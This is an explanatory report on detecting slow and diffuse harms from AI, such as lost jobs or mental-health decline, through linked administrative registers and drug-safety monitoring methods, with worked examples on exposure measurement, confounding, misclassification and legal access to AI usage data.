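# Detecting slow harms from AI with linked administrative records

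## Registers, drug-safety monitoring and slow harms

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, which is needed because some harms come to light only after very large numbers of people have taken a drug, or have taken it for years. Regulators use reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers, along with records that hospitals, pharmacies and insurers keep for their own purposes. Since about 2019, researchers in medical informatics have proposed similar monitoring for artificial intelligence. A chatbot, a hiring filter or a program that ranks patients by risk can also reach millions of people after fairly short testing. Some of the harm these systems might do, such as a career that never starts or a slow decline in mental health, may not show up anywhere except in hospital, wage and welfare records.

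### What trials miss

A new drug goes through clinical trials before a regulator approves it. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that these trials generally enrol no more than 3,000 people. The trials also tend to leave out many of the patients who will later take the drug, including the old, the very young, and people who have several illnesses or take other medicines.

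A trial of that size can miss rare side effects. European product labels class a side effect as "very rare" when it affects fewer than one user in 10,000. If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000 and all 3,000 participants take the drug, the chance that none of them has the reaction is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. If five million people then take the drug, about 500 of them will have the reaction.

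Trials miss harms that appear after they end. Sørensen, Kristensen and colleagues (2023), in *Health registries as research tools*, give the example of congenital heart disease, which doctors often diagnose only many years after it begins. A study that follows children for one year after birth can miss the milder cases. Small increases in a common illness are also hard to detect, because untreated participants get the illness too and a slightly higher number of cases among treated participants looks like chance.

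Drug regulators respond in two ways. The older method relies on spontaneous reports, which are accounts of suspected harm that people choose to send in. In the United States these go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through its MedWatch programme, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a database of them called EudraVigilance. A report describes the patient, the drug and dose, the reaction and any other drugs the patient was taking. Reports can arrive within days of an injury, but they do not show how many people took the drug without trouble, or how many had the same reaction and did not report it.

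The other method is active surveillance, the regular analysis of records that exist whether or not anyone suspects a harm. Congress pushed the FDA toward active surveillance in 2007, three years after the painkiller rofecoxib was withdrawn over heart attacks. The FDA launched its Sentinel Initiative in May 2008 to complement the reporting system. In Sentinel, insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the same analysis on it and send back the results.

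### The Danish registers

American patients change insurers and hospitals, so their records end up spread across different systems. Denmark, which has about six million inhabitants, has a simpler system. Every resident has had a personal number since 1968, and new residents receive one at birth or on immigration. Public institutions and health services use this number in all their dealings with the person. The number links a set of registers, which are continuously updated administrative records of a whole population.

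| Register | What it holds | Since |
|---|---|---|
| National Patient Register | Hospital admissions, with dates, diagnoses and selected treatments; outpatient and emergency visits from 1995 | 1977 |
| National Prescription Register | Prescriptions that community pharmacies dispense: date, drug, quantity | 1995 |
| Register of Causes of Death | Date and cause of every death | 1943 |
| Employment Statistics of Employees | Earnings, hours, occupation and industry for every job, month by month | 2008 |

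The health entries in this table follow the data description in *Major bleeding and thromboembolic complications associated with antithrombotic treatment*, a Danish study of people with an irregular heartbeat and newly diagnosed cancer. The study took each patient's blood thinner from pharmacy records, bleeds and clots from hospital records, and deaths from the death register. Record linkage means joining entries about the same person or firm from different registers. In many countries it involves guesswork with names and birth dates, but in Denmark an analyst matches one number. EMA's *Landspatientregisteret (National Patient Register)* (2022), a catalogue entry for researchers, lists the match with the prescription, birth, death and population registers as 100% complete.

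The earnings data come from employers, who report wages to an income register at the tax ministry. Statistics Denmark's *Statistical presentation* explains how the national statistics office turns those reports into counts of jobs and paid hours.

Sørensen and colleagues list the advantages of registers for health research. Registers are large enough for studying rare exposures and outcomes that take years to appear. They include nearly everyone, so results don't depend on who agreed to take part. Clerks and doctors also make the entries without any particular study in mind. This matters a good deal for AI because it is so heavily reported. A run of newspaper stories about chatbots and mental illness could multiply complaints without any change in the number of people falling ill, but it would have much less influence on whether a hospital admits someone.

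European regulators already use these data to study sensitive subjects. EMA's *Danish Health Data Registries* (2024) lists a study of suicidality rates among men, including men taking finasteride, a drug for hair loss and enlarged prostates.

### Exposure, outcome and relative risk

In an invented example of such an analysis, a country has one million adults, and 100,000 of them talk to an AI companion app every day. Daily use is the exposure, the contact with the suspected cause of harm. The outcome, the recorded event that may be a harm, is a hospital contact for depression within the following year. The registers show 300 such contacts among daily users and 1,800 among the other adults, and no person has more than one.

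The raw counts are misleading because there are nine times as many non-users as users. Dividing each count by its denominator, the number of people who could have had the outcome, gives 3 per 1,000 among users and 2 per 1,000 among non-users. Relative risk is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, here 3/2, or 1.5.

The excess of 100 users with a hospital contact is unlikely to be due to chance. At the non-users' rate, 200 users would have had a contact, and a count of that size typically varies by about 14 either way (the square root of 200). The excess is about seven times that. A trial-sized group of 3,000 users with the same rates would have nine cases where six were expected, and chance alone produces nine or more about 15% of the time. A complaints office that received 40 letters from users could not calculate a rate from the letters alone.

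So the national figures contain a signal, a pattern that justifies investigation but does not by itself show cause. The next step is to look for confounding, which occurs when something linked to both exposure and outcome creates a false association or distorts a real one. Age is an obvious possible confounder.

| Age | Users | Cases | Per 1,000 | Non-users | Cases | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
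| Under 30 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 225,000 | 1,125 | 5 |
| 30 and over | 50,000 | 50 | 1 | 675,000 | 675 | 1 |
| All | 100,000 | 300 | 3 | 900,000 | 1,800 | 2 |

The app did not affect depression, and within each age group the relative risk is exactly 1. The apparent effect comes entirely from the difference in age between users and non-users. Young adults in this country have more depression, and they make up half of the users but a quarter of the non-users.

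The correction was easy because every register records age. Sørensen and colleagues describe a harder case, obesity, which confounds many medical studies. The Danish hospital register has no field for an exact body-mass index, and doctors seldom enter the diagnosis codes for overweight that it does accept. Loneliness would pose the same problem in a study of a companion app. Lonely people may be more likely to start using the app and more likely to become depressed, but the hospital, pharmacy and payroll registers contain no measure of loneliness.

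### Acute, slow and diffuse harms

How useful linked records are depends on how quickly the harm follows its cause. Acute harms follow quickly. If a hospital's dosing software recommends ten times the right amount of insulin and the patient collapses within the hour, the nurse has seen both events and has good reason to report them. Spontaneous reports and public databases of AI incidents suit such cases.

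A slow harm appears months or years after exposure begins. A trainee radiologist who relies on AI readings from the first day of training might miss tumours five years later whenever the system is down. By then the radiologist may have moved to another hospital, and the training hospital may have replaced its software. A patient whose tumour is missed would have no reason to connect the error to the training hospital or the software used there.

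A diffuse harm is a small rise in a common bad outcome across many people, with no single case clearly due to the cause. For example, a benefits agency might handle 400,000 valid claims a year and wrongly refuse 5% of them. If it installs a screening program and the share rises to 5.5%, there are 2,000 extra wrongful refusals on top of the 20,000 that would have happened anyway, and none of the 22,000 claimants can tell which group they are in. A local office with 1,000 valid claims would go from 50 wrongful refusals to 55, well within an ordinary year's variation. Across the country, the increase is far too large to be chance, but detecting it requires a count of wrongful refusals, and a refusal is identified as wrongful only if the claimant appeals or an auditor checks it.

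Many of the harms people fear from AI are both slow and diffuse. If firms hire somewhat fewer beginners because software does beginners' work, each rejection looks ordinary, and the lost earnings build up over a decade.

### How fresh the records are

Deaths reach the Danish records fastest. The civil register updates vital status daily, according to *The Danish Infection Cohort*, and *Understanding the incidence of atrial fibrillation and stroke in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy patients* reports that all deaths are recorded within 14 days. EMA's catalogue lists monthly updates for the hospital and pharmacy data. An analyst with direct access is therefore perhaps one to two months behind events, although the catalogue gives only the interval between updates. EMA's own research network uses a copy that is converted to a common international format and updated once a year.

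National payroll totals are available nearly as quickly. Preliminary monthly employment figures appear about 52 days after the month ends, according to Statistics Denmark's *Timeliness and punctuality*, and the office revises them every month until the final quarterly release. Researchers can get the individual records behind those figures one year after the reference period, according to Statistics Denmark's *Accessibility and clarity*. It also says that these standard files leave out the employee's link to a particular workplace and keep only the workplace's industry, sector and location. Researchers studying whether firms that adopt AI reduce their staff need that link and must get it from another dataset.

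Company accounts are the slowest records to become available. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied AI chatbots in the Danish labour market with payroll records that ran to December 2024, but their data on firms' revenues stopped at 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. They therefore limited their analysis of effects to workers' pay, hours and jobs.

A delay of two months, or even twelve, adds little when a harm takes five years to develop. The delay matters more because AI products change often. A drug is the same molecule from one year to the next, but by the time a year-old payroll file reaches a researcher, the developer may have replaced the AI model people were using when the file was made, and a finding about the old model may not hold for the new one.

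### What the registers leave out

The largest omission from the registers described above is AI. They have no field for whether a person used a chatbot or whether software contributed to a decision about that person. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore had to survey workers. They sent invitations to workers' official digital mailboxes and linked the answers to the payroll register by personal number.

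Their survey also gives some idea of how much change at work is missing from administrative records. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted the tools reported taking on entirely new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with about 8% in workplaces without such initiatives. Humlum and Vestergaard write that changes of this kind "typically go unrecorded". An office clerk who now spends the morning correcting machine-written letters has the same occupation code, paid hours and salary as before. The records also wouldn't show if the clerk's own writing got worse over the years.

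The payroll statistics also cover only employees, so self-employed people appear in them only if they also have a job with an employer. This gap matters for studying AI because translators, illustrators and copywriters often work freelance. If a freelance translator loses half their clients, the statistics do not record a job loss.

Health registers also miss problems that people never take to a doctor, and they lack detail on some that people do. Danish general practitioners' diagnoses are not available in the administrative registers, so conditions treated mostly in general practice, such as migraine and high blood pressure, are hard to study. *Use of healthcare services and prescription medication prior to sarcoma diagnosis* puts coverage of contacts with general practitioners at nearly 100%, but physiotherapy that patients arrange and pay for entirely themselves is missing. Someone who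 talks to their family doctor about distress would therefore appear as one more visit, perhaps followed by a prescription, and someone who tells nobody would not appear at all. According to EMA's catalogue entry, the Danish health data include no quality-of-life measures, lifestyle factors or patient-reported information.

The registers also miss some people. Undocumented migrants can get health care in Denmark under a temporary number, but researchers cannot follow them over time, according to *Prescription of antimicrobials in primary health care as a marker*. These migrants may be among the people with the most to lose from an automated decision.

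Incomplete records can still support a sound study if researchers know how much is missing. Pharmacies sell ibuprofen without prescription, and those sales are not linked to a personal number. But total sales are known, so Sørensen and colleagues could calculate that prescriptions account for about 75% of the ibuprofen sold in Denmark. They judge that the missing quarter rarely affects results. An equivalent calculation for chatbots would need usage totals from the companies that run them.

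Registers can also show a harm that did not happen. Recorded heart attacks in Denmark rose between 2000 and 2004 and then fell back. Sørensen and colleagues attribute the rise to a new definition, introduced in 2000, that counted a blood protein called troponin as evidence of a heart attack. Doctors were probably detecting more heart attacks even though people were not having more. Software that drafts clinical notes or suggests diagnosis codes could produce a similar temporary rise, which would coincide with the arrival of AI.

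### From pharmacovigilance to algorithmovigilance

The idea of applying drug monitoring to AI got its name from Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher who then headed the Regenstrief Institute, a medical research centre in Indianapolis. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement*, he recalled a meeting in Portland, Oregon, where the question arose of how to handle the unintended consequences of machine learning. He suggested "something akin to pharmacovigilance, namely algorithmovigilance". The word was in public use by December 2019, when the Regenstrief Institute's *Algorithmovigilance* (2019) described a panel on the subject at an American Medical Informatics Association policy forum.

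Later writers usually cite Embí's 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*, which responded to a study by IBM scientists comparing ways of removing bias from algorithms that predict postpartum depression. The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) summarises the argument that algorithms need the same kind of study that establishes whether a new drug works and is safe before patients receive it. According to this summary, algorithms also vary more than drugs do, because their performance changes with the data, the setting and the people who use them, so a tool that helps in one hospital can do harm in another. Embí defined algorithmovigilance as the evaluation, monitoring, understanding and prevention of "adverse effects of algorithms in health care". Embí (2024) presented the same definition to a US federal advisory committee on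 health technology.

Balendran and colleagues turned the analogy into five principles. Hospitals and regulators should keep evaluating an AI system after approval, using data from other institutions and later periods. Anyone in contact with the system, including patients, should be able to report an "adverse AI-system reaction", giving the software version and the circumstances as well as the injury. Reports should use standard terms, so that two hospitals describe the same fault in the same way. Investigators should establish whether the system caused the event. Doctors and patients should learn of known problems through something like the leaflet in a medicine packet.

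This version of the analogy leaves out most of what bears on slow harms. For drugs, Balendran and colleagues describe studies that follow larger populations for longer and look at more outcomes. For AI, they mainly describe testing the model on new data and asking whether staff and patients find it useful, with hardly any attention to what happened to the patients five years later. The principle on causes is also hard to apply to slow harms. With a drug, a doctor can stop the treatment, see whether the reaction goes away, and perhaps start it again. For AI, Balendran and colleagues propose reproducing the error and removing parts of the system one at a time to find the faulty one. This is a sensible way to trace a wrong output, but it does not help with a lost skill or a lost job, which would not come back when someone switched the software off.

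They acknowledge other differences between AI systems and drugs. Developers can update an AI system far more easily than a manufacturer can change a drug, many models reach users without standard validation, and monitoring them requires access to patients' health records, whereas drug-safety studies can use de-identified data.

In 2025, a working group that California's governor had asked for advice on the most capable AI models recommended a system for reporting adverse events from AI, similar to those in medicine. The group argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators could act on many of the problems such a system uncovered. The proposal resembles MedWatch more than Sentinel because it starts from someone noticing a harm. The report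 also does not cover AI's effects on labour, although the registers are strongest on employment.

Work from 2026 is more practical and is limited to hospitals. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that has written a separate monitoring plan for each of its algorithms since the spring of 2024. *Precision perioperative AI*, a review of AI in anaesthesia, calls for the same rigour as for drugs or devices, including studies, ideally randomised, that measure whether patients do better. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a viewpoint article, defines algorithmovigilance most broadly, including user behaviour, complaints and people whom a system wrongly shuts out. It recommends putting alert thresholds, the names of responsible staff and criteria for withdrawal in writing before anyone switches the system on. A hospital can do all of this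 with its own data, but no hospital monitors the registers that cover graduates who never got a first job or claimants who were wrongly refused.

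## Measuring who is exposed to AI

Drug-safety studies in Denmark measure exposure using the entry a pharmacy makes for each prescription it dispenses. Because the law requires a prescription for these drugs, a person with no entry almost certainly did not get the drug from a pharmacy, so the same file identifies both exposed and unexposed people. Each product has a standard code and each package a known number of doses, so an analyst can estimate when treatment began, how heavy it was and when it stopped. The pharmacist makes the entry before any side effect appears, so a later illness cannot influence it. However, the entry does not prove that the patient took the tablets.

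AI use has no equivalent of pharmacy dispensing records. Anyone can use a chatbot on a private phone, sometimes without an account, and no public body learns of it. Companies also build AI into search engines, word processors and customer-service lines, where people may use it without noticing. There is no agreed unit of dose, and measuring time alone would treat ten minutes a day of help with spelling the same as ten minutes a day of talk about suicide. People can also be exposed without using AI themselves, as when a benefits agency scores their claims with software.

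### Personal and ambient exposure

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research between ambient exposure, the concentration of pollutants in the shared air, and personal exposure, the amount one individual takes in. For AI, personal exposure is a person's own use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom, and ambient exposure is the AI that institutions and platforms apply to everyone they deal with. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still have an algorithm decide their insurance claim, rank their news feed or set their waiting time in an emergency department.

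Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits. Exposure to pollution depends on where a person lives, whereas one model update can change the exposure of millions of people in different countries on the same day. AI can also have benefits, and moderate use might help people whom heavy use would harm. Some behaviour fits both categories. For example, a person scrolling through health videos has chosen to watch videos that an algorithm selected.

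An analyst can use the distinction between personal and ambient exposure to decide which records to look for. Measuring personal exposure requires data on individuals. For ambient exposure, it may be enough to know which office or hospital switched on which system and when, because everyone that office or hospital dealt with afterwards was exposed.

The framework lists five things to measure for individuals: access (devices, connection and skills), the tools a person uses, intensity (how often, for how long and whether use is growing), purpose, and dependency (how far the person relies on the tools). For institutions, it lists the regulations that apply, the platform's rules, such as those on safety filters and data retention, and properties of the model, including its training data, its biases and how often the developer updates it.

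A yes-or-no measure of AI use would hide differences in how often people use it and for what. In a survey of 1,163 American adults reported by Parikh and colleagues, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. Black adults were the most likely to use it for health, at 30% compared with 16% of white adults, although the subgroups were small. If chatbots give bad medical advice, the harm may therefore appear first in a group that an overall usage figure would not identify.

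Most knowledge of AI use comes from the companies that provide it, and their data have no population denominator. A company can count the users who mention self-harm in a given month, but it cannot calculate a relative risk without data on non-users. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking using only data on people who buy cigarettes. They call for AI exposure registries modelled on pharmacovigilance networks. For now, researchers rely on surveys, scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI, AI companies' usage logs, and records that a few hospitals keep of each use of AI.

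### Surveys linked to registers

The most direct method is to ask people whether they use AI and link their answers to their administrative records, as Humlum and Vestergaard did with Danish workers. Surveys also reach non-users, so they provide the missing denominator for calculating the share of people who use AI. Researchers can also ask people why they use a tool and whether they could manage without it.

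The main weakness of surveys is their small size. Suppose 25,000 people answer, half of them daily chatbot users, and that two in every 1,000 non-users have a hospital contact for depression within a year. If the true relative risk is 1.5, the survey would contain about 25 cases among non-users and 37 or 38 among users. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in nine. Surveys can therefore show effects on wages, which almost every worker has, much more easily than effects on hospital admissions, which few people have in a given year. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes a similar limit in American labour surveys, whose samples are often too small to give usage rates for detailed occupations.

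People also misjudge how much time they spend on digital services. Parikh and colleagues suggest checking their answers against usage data that phones collect automatically. Such checks would not help with ambient exposure, because a job applicant cannot report a filter that rejected the application before anyone read it. A larger problem is that most surveys are still not linked to data on outcomes. According to Parikh and colleagues, no nationally representative survey linked AI use to health outcomes as of April 2026.

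### Exposure indices

Analysts can use an exposure index to estimate who is exposed to AI without surveying people. The index scores each occupation by how much of its work AI could do, or by how much people already use AI for that work. An analyst then attaches the score to every payroll record with the matching occupation code.

The most widely used index is the Eloundou score, named after the first author of *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study led by a team at OpenAI. It starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Human raters and the model GPT-4 judged whether a large language model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the result. The score for an occupation is

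β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 is the share of tasks that meet this test with the language model alone, and E2 is the further share that meet it only with additional software built around the model. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which six meet the test directly and eight need extra software, has E1 = 0.3 and E2 = 0.4, so β = 0.5.

In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Hernæs and Kostøl (2026) mapped the scores onto Norwegian occupations. One group of software developers scores 0.77, general office clerks 0.60, nurses 0.34, office cleaners 0.03 and building caretakers zero. The scores cover 397 of the 407 occupation codes in the Norwegian data, so an analyst can classify nearly the whole workforce. They date from early 2023, so later layoffs or hiring booms cannot have influenced them.

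However, the score does not measure use. A clerk who never uses a chatbot gets the same 0.60 as a colleague who uses one all day. *GPTs are GPTs* says it measures "what is technically feasible now", and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, also warns that the score is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI.

The score also depends on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the original rubric and assigned average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The raters disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Converting scores between countries adds further error because American and Norwegian occupation codes often do not correspond one to one, and 58% of the Norwegian scores involve at least one partial match.

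The Anthropic Economic Index is based on how people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, instead of on judgement. Anthropic uses software to match each conversation in a sample to the nearest O\*NET task, and publishes each task's share of the conversations. The index also separates automation, where the user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user works through it with the model. This distinction is useful for studying jobs because the two may affect employment in opposite directions. But Hernæs and Kostøl note that the conversations include private use, experiments and failed attempts. They could match the index to only 352 of the 407 Norwegian occupation codes because Claude's use is concentrated in a few occupations.

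Yin and Ogut measured how much the concentration of AI use in certain occupations distorts results. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52% on the enterprise version. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but account for 0.7% of conversations. Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an exposure score that differed only in their platform data, and ran the same employment analysis on each. A one standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest consumer data and 0.22 points using the latest. Switching from consumer to enterprise data reversed the sign of the estimate at every release.

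Their correction divides each occupation's score by its over-representation, measured as its share of the platform's conversations over its share of employment. This shrank the estimated employment effect by 93% for the Claude-based score and by 42% for one based on Microsoft Copilot. The correction adjusts for which occupations use the platform, but not for which tasks workers bring to it or for people who have left. An illustrator who loses all their work to AI stops having work conversations on the platform, so a usage index records less exposure after the harm has happened.

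Some newer measures combine the two approaches. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one by Massenkoff and McCrory that counts a task as exposed only if it accounts for at least 100 sampled Claude queries and scores at least 0.5 on the Eloundou rubric. This excludes feasible tasks that people rarely give to Claude, but the measure still depends on the 2023 ratings and on who uses Claude.

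Much of the current evidence on AI and jobs relies on these indices. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) link both the Eloundou score and the Anthropic index to American payroll records that cover millions of workers. Job titles are missing for roughly 30% of their sample, and they fill gaps from the same worker's other months where they can. The payroll records show precisely who lost or gained a job, but the study measures exposure by occupation and has no data on whether any given worker, or that worker's employer, used AI.

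### Usage logs

Unlike indices, AI companies' logs record who sent each message, when, to which version of the model and about what. The largest published study of such logs is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and university economists. By July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. The team drew a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, removed identifying details and had language models sort the messages by topic and purpose, so that no researcher read them.

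The study also linked a sample of accounts to data on users' employment and education. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* explains that an outside vendor held the data in a data clean room, where the researchers could run only aggregated queries approved in advance. The vendor returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The team found that educated users in highly paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work.

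More than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work, and occupational indices are not designed to measure such use. An office cleaner with an exposure score of 0.03 may spend every evening talking to a chatbot. The logs are therefore a far better source than any index for studies of mental health or loneliness.

The clean room shows that a company can link accounts to outside records without giving researchers the conversations. But Chatterji and colleagues linked accounts to people's occupations, and a study of slow harm would have to link accounts to what happened to their users years later. Their sample also came from consumer plans, which excludes accounts provided by employers, and OpenAI's logs do not show whether someone who stopped using ChatGPT gave up chatbots or moved to Claude or Gemini. Researchers would still lack a denominator unless the vendor also held records on people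 with no account.

### Logs made at the point of use

A hospital can log AI use as it happens. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for this called MedLog, modelled on the event logs that computer systems keep. Each time a person or program runs a medical AI model, MedLog creates a record with nine fields: a header with the time and a unique identifier, the model and its version, the user, the patient or claim concerned, the inputs, internal steps such as reasoning traces, the output, the outcome, and any feedback. Hospitals can add the outcome once they know it. Four hospital systems have tried MedLog.

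| Site | Task of the AI | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warn of deterioration in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Track tetanus from wearable sensors | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Report on the quality of sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predict who will miss an appointment | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

Staff in Bern had complained about alarms right after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in a patient's first hour. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors. The log also showed that the model predicted lower risk the longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Nobody at the bedside had noticed this fault. In New York, the attendance predictions got worse during severe weather.

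MedLog is the closest of the available sources to a record of a dispensed prescription, because it ties a particular model version to a particular patient at a particular time. It also captures ambient exposure, since the hospital makes the entry whether or not the patient knows about the software. If the patient field held a personal number, an analyst could follow everyone a model had assessed through later hospital and death records. The pilots did not attempt this, and each ran for less than a year. MedLog would also not record a doctor's question to a chatbot on a private phone, and employers, lenders and benefits agencies have no similar standard in general use.

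### How errors in the exposure record distort results

All these sources put some people in the wrong group. Suppose a country has one million adults and half are exposed to some AI product. A bad outcome occurs in 12 per 1,000 exposed people and 10 per 1,000 unexposed people, so the true relative risk is 1.2. Suppose also that the exposure record is correct for 70% of people in each group.

| Recorded as | Truly exposed | Truly unexposed | Cases | Per 1,000 |
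|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 350,000 | 150,000 | 5,700 | 11.4 |
| Unexposed | 150,000 | 350,000 | 5,300 | 10.6 |

The analyst calculates a relative risk of 11.4/10.6, or about 1.08. Each recorded group contains many people who belong in the other, which brings the two rates closer together. The gap has shrunk from 2 cases per 1,000 to 0.8, so a study would need about six times as many people to detect it with the same confidence. A national register could still show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but adding more years of records would not remove the bias, and the estimate would stay at about 1.08.

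Errors of this kind hide harms when they are unrelated to the outcome. Only then can analysts infer, as some do, that the real effect is at least as large as the one they find. Suppose the product has no effect and both groups have 10 cases per 1,000, but doctors ask patients with depression about chatbots, so the record is correct for 80% of exposed patients who fall ill and for 70% of everyone else. The recorded exposed group then has 5,500 cases and the unexposed group 4,500, giving a relative risk of about 1.22. A difference of ten percentage points in the accuracy of the record has produced a false effect as large as the true one in the first example. Drug studies avoid this problem because the pharmacy records the drug before the outcome occurs. Usage logs and MedLog also record exposure in advance, but a survey that asks people about past AI use after they have become ill or lost a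 job is open to this error.

### When almost everyone is exposed

The comparison becomes much harder as AI spreads. If 95% of the same million adults are exposed and the record is still correct for 70%, 285,000 of the 320,000 people it lists as unexposed are exposed. The true relative risk of 1.2 now appears as 1.01.

Even perfect records of who is exposed to AI would not guarantee a good comparison group. If 95% of people used AI, the other 5% would probably be older and have less schooling, and their health and earnings would differ for reasons unrelated to AI. When people are exposed through services rather than their own use, there may be no comparison group at all, for example if every hospital in a country uses the same triage software. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the general problem in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a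 day, he argued, studies of individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

If few unexposed people were left, analysts would have to compare heavy users with light users, one model version with another, or places that adopted a system early with places that adopted it late. These comparisons require data on when people were exposed, how much, and to which version, as well as whether they were exposed at all. Those data are hard to reconstruct afterwards, so someone has to start collecting them while there are still unexposed people to compare.

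### The Danish mobile-phone cohort

Danish researchers faced much the same problem with mobile phones. They obtained lists of subscribers from the phone companies, identified about 420,000 people who had taken out a private subscription between 1982 and 1995, and used personal identification numbers to link them to the national cancer register. *Use of mobile phones and risk of brain tumours* (Frei, Poulsen and colleagues, 2011) followed 358,403 of these subscribers up to 2007, for a total of 3.8 million years of observation. Tumours of the brain and nervous system were about as common among them as among other adults. For men who had held a subscription for at least 13 years, the relative risk was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.27).

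A subscription is a rough measure of phone use, since some subscribers hardly called anyone and some non-subscribers borrowed a phone. The lists also included about 200,000 company subscriptions without a named user. The researchers had to drop these, so many business users, probably among the heaviest callers of the period, counted as unexposed. Everyone who got a first phone after 1995 also counted as unexposed, and by 2007 that was a large part of the country. These errors pull the relative risk towards 1, so the study could have missed a modest risk among heavy users.

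A large risk from mobile phones would have been easier to detect in national trends. *Mobile phone use and incidence of glioma in the Nordic countries 1979–2008*, by Deltour, Auvinen and colleagues (2012), found no clear change in the rate of glioma, the main type of malignant brain tumour, while phones went from rare to nearly universal. National trends can be studied without identifying individual users, but they work best for diseases with a stable rate and few other causes. Depression and unemployment have less stable rates and many other causes.

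A chatbot study based on a list of paying subscribers would repeat the Danish problem almost exactly, because it would count people on free plans and workers who use an employer's account as unexposed.

### Legal access to usage data

Drug regulators can require manufacturers to report on safety, while AI companies mostly decide what to release. The closest equivalent to the drug makers' duty is Article 72 of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. This would cover much ambient exposure, but the data stay with the provider, and the article gives outside researchers no right to see them. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for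 a harm that takes five years to appear. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this type.

Researchers have a better claim to data under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From then on, vetted researchers can request internal data under Article 40 if their work helps to detect systemic risks (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The Commission's examples of such risks include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental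 well-being, but not job losses.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. It is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people know ChatGPT through its chat function, which often does not search the web. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging. However, OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case that chat is one. It is therefore uncertain whether companion-style conversations, the most likely source of slow psychological harm, are covered.

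American lawmakers have focused on jobs, mostly by asking employers whether AI caused a layoff. Several states have added the question to the notices that companies must file before mass layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that New York has asked since 2025 and that no company has cited AI in a notice in the year since. Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026, and California's will follow in July 2027, with quarterly statewide summaries. In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require private firms and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Members have introduced it in both chambers, but it has not become law.

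New York's count of zero is hard to reconcile with national figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts. Giella reports that the firm attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, 21% of the total. Both numbers depend on what employers choose to say. An employer may blame AI for cuts that had other causes, or leave a box unticked to avoid bad publicity. A layoff notice is therefore closer to a spontaneous report than to an exposure record, because it gives one party's opinion about a cause and covers only firms that cut jobs. This excludes firms that simply hire fewer beginners, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues find most of the change.

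A second New York bill would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). This data would be more useful because firms that had cut nobody would also have to report, which would provide a comparison group. If the state let researchers match the reports to payroll records, they could compare firms by their own AI use instead of inferring it from job titles. The legislature passed the bill in June 2026. In late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

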